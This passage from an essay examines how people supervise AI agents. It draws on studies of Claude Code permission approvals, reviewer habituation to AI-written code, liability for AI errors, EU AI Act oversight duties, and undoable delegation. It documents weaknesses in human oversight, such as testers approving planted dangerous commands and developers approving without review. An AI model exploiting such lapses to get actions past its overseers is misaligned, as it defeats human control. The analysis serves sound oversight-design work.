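People also change how they supervise AI systems as they get used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. At the time, the agent asked permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. New users let it do everything without asking in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about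 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise, but have switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, so she has less need to interrupt. Interruptions also don't always catch mistakes. In 17% of cases, people interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had the help they needed.

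People who approve each action may not be supervising carefully. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. That alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the requests are probably harmless. But when Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among people who had already seen 50 or more requests.

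Anthropic published these figures to defend its decision to replace most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people are bad at judging such requests. The testers were also working on an unfamiliar project where they had little to lose. But a dangerous command is just as dangerous late in a session as it is early on, so good judgment does not easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%.

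### Earned trust or complacency?

Supervising a system less can be reasonable as evidence of its reliability builds up. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The reviewers approved 30.1% of these submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. They also wrote fewer comments on the agents' code, averaging 1.01 per review in their earliest reviews and 0.79 in their latest.

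Yu and colleagues think this looks more like habit than earned trust, but their results fit either explanation. They argue that reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would have approved more code but inspected it as closely as before. However, reviewers who looked just as hard would still write fewer comments if the code had improved, and it also makes sense to look less hard when faults become rarer. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality, which they would need to tell the two explanations apart.

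To tell the two apart, we need to know how many faulty submissions people approve. Suppose a reviewer approves 30 of her first 100 submissions and 37 of her last 100. If those were exactly the sound submissions in each batch, the agents have earned her trust. If only 30 were sound in each batch, at least seven of her later approvals were mistakes. Her approval rate is the same in either case. A company can find out by tracing later bugs back to the reviews that missed them, or by planting faults in submissions to see whether reviewers catch them.

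Earned trust should also depend on the task. Someone with good reason to let an agent write tests may have no reason to let it change security settings, and should become more careful again after a serious error or a major update. Participants interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they adjusted their supervision to the risk and complexity of a task, but also to time pressure. One blocked the agent from certain folders and commands in advance, which makes it reasonable to pay less attention to the agent's remaining actions.

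Wu and colleagues' survey is less encouraging. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much freedom they gave agents, while differences between kinds of work explained about 2%. Much of the rest could come from individuals adjusting to the task in their own ways. But developers who gave agents more freedom were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. For most kinds of action, developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical or other serious harm reported approving without close review more often than other developers did. These are self-reports, and approving a familiar command at a glance can be reasonable, but being less careful when more is at stake would be harder to justify.

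### Who answers for the mistake?

If a doctor misses a growth because she isn't paying attention, her patient can blame her. The critics of "trustworthy AI" argue that when an AI system makes a strange error, there may be nobody to blame. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they foresaw it, or would have foreseen it if they had taken some step that they neglected.
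2. Nobody can yet predict what strange errors a system will make or what will trigger them.
3. The people who built and used the system therefore didn't neglect any step that would have warned them.
4. So nobody is to blame for the harm.

Even when somebody is to blame, it can be hard to work out who. One company may train a model, another may adapt it for medicine, and a hospital may install it on its own equipment.

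The critics still blame developers who test a system carelessly for the ordinary errors they miss. They also think a hospital that knows strange errors happen has to allow for them and may need to warn patients.

This last concession weakens the argument. A hospital can't predict which patient's brain tumour a system will misdiagnose as meningitis, but it can predict that the system will make mistakes of this kind, and have a doctor look at the scans. Failures also become foreseeable when they are repeated. The first time a driverless car enters a closed work zone, its makers may be able to say that nobody could have expected it, but they can't say that by the twelfth time.

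The critics propose compensating victims of harms that nobody could have prevented, without first finding someone to blame. New Zealand has done this for accidental injuries of all kinds since 1974. Under such a scheme, a patient injured by a wrong diagnosis could be compensated without proving which of three companies had been negligent.

One reply is that whoever deploys a system remains responsible for what it does, even if they are not at fault, because they chose to use it, benefit from it and can switch it off. In many countries, someone who keeps a tiger has to pay for the injuries it causes if it escapes, however strong the cage was. Somebody can therefore be liable for a harm even when nobody is to blame for it.

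Both sides can agree that an injured patient should get money, but who pays affects whether a hospital uses the system. Suppose a system seriously harms one patient in 10,000 and each injury costs $500,000, which averages $50 per patient. A hospital that pays this itself will use the system only if its other benefits are worth more than $50 per patient. If a public fund pays, the hospital has a financial reason to use the system even if it saves only $10 per patient. The hospital should therefore pay, or contribute to a fund at a rate that rises with the harm its systems do, and should be able to recover money from a developer who sold it a faulty product.

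Blame can also fall on whoever happened to approve the output. In Wu and colleagues' survey, half of the developers said they sometimes let through code they only partly understood because rewriting it would have taken too long. Nearly as many (46%) feared being held responsible for such code. It is fair to blame a reviewer who had the time and information to catch an error and didn't bother, but not one whose employer relied on her for oversight while giving her 200 outputs an hour to check.

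### What the law asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. myctrl.tools' *Human Oversight* also lists the powers to disregard the system's output and to stop the system. For some systems that identify people from their faces or bodies, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

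These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, and some websites still give that date. An amending law of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products (Data Protection Report, 2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards that companies need in order to comply. The amending law also softened a duty that already applies. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to support this.

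Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people can't do what the policies require. They follow wrong outputs, reject right ones, and are poor at telling the two apart. Green thinks the policies can therefore do harm by making a flawed algorithm seem safe to adopt and by letting the agency and the seller avoid responsibility when it fails.

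Later evidence mostly supports the first part of this criticism, and it counts especially against the idea that overseers should remain aware of their bias. Training in how to evaluate AI output didn't protect the doctors in Pakistan from flawed advice. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Knowing about the problems doesn't seem to have made them more careful, though it probably isn't why they reviewed less closely.

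Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it requires companies to supply systems that people are able to oversee, and doesn't assume that people have this ability. A company whose overseers miss nearly every planted error arguably hasn't complied. How much this requirement achieves depends on enforcement, because the article requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", and a regulator might accept a stop button and a training certificate. Green proposes that an agency should have to show that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm, and regulators could apply the article in much the same way.

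Oversight can also work without anyone catching individual errors. California's regulator didn't need to drive better than Waymo's cars to notice a pattern of dangerous incidents and take the cars off the freeways. People are not always bad at judging single cases, as the field trial with child protection workers showed. The law would do more good if it required companies to find out which kind of oversight their staff can manage.

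### Is it still your decision if you can take it back?

Suppose the woman with the fever recovers and lets an agent manage all her medical appointments. She no longer chooses the doctor or the time, but she chose the agent and can dismiss it. She seems no less in control of her life than a shop owner who hires a manager. If she made every decision herself, she would have less time for the decisions she cares about.

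This is less clear if she never chose to delegate. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can decide how much autonomy to give an agent instead of treating it as an inevitable result of the agent's abilities. When Anthropic replaced most permission requests in Claude Code, users who had set their own default kept it, while many others got the new default with a notice and could change it back with a keystroke. Leaving the new setting in place was a choice for users who read the notice, but hardly one for those who dismissed it unread.

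In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill argued that people shouldn't be free to sell themselves into slavery, because they would give up all later use of their freedom. People who hand over a decision but can take it back keep that freedom. Even a commitment they can't take back may be a way of exercising control if it is limited. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. An investor who knows that she panics might tell an agent to ignore any order to sell for 30 days. Both set the terms and later get their freedom back. Handing over decisions permanently, on terms someone else can change, is much closer to what worried Mill.

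A right to take back control is worth little to someone who can't use it. Using it requires, among other things, that somebody still has the skill to do the job. The person taking back control needn't have that skill themselves. A patient can rely on a pharmacist's knowledge of drugs, and a hospital whose doctors are out of practice can send them elsewhere to retrain. But if a whole profession has stopped practising, there may be nobody left to teach the skill.

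The woman also needs a practical alternative to her agent. She can easily dismiss it if the clinic still takes bookings by phone. If the clinic accepts bookings only from agents, she can at most switch to another one, and even that will be hard if the first keeps two years of her medical history in a form no other agent can read.

Dismissing an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. Anthropic used its own model to classify nearly a million actions by agents and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, about eight of every 1,000 actions can't be undone. It makes sense to require approval for those eight and let the agent do the rest without asking, especially as people pay less attention after dozens of requests. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, 59% of the answers mentioned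 limits on what agents can do, a clear view of what they are doing, or a way to undo it.

Finally, she needs a record of what the agent decided. Suppose the clinic offered her an earlier appointment and the agent turned it down because it clashed with a meeting. Without a log, she won't know to ask for the appointment back or to tell the agent that her health comes first. Only 20% of the developers in the survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions.
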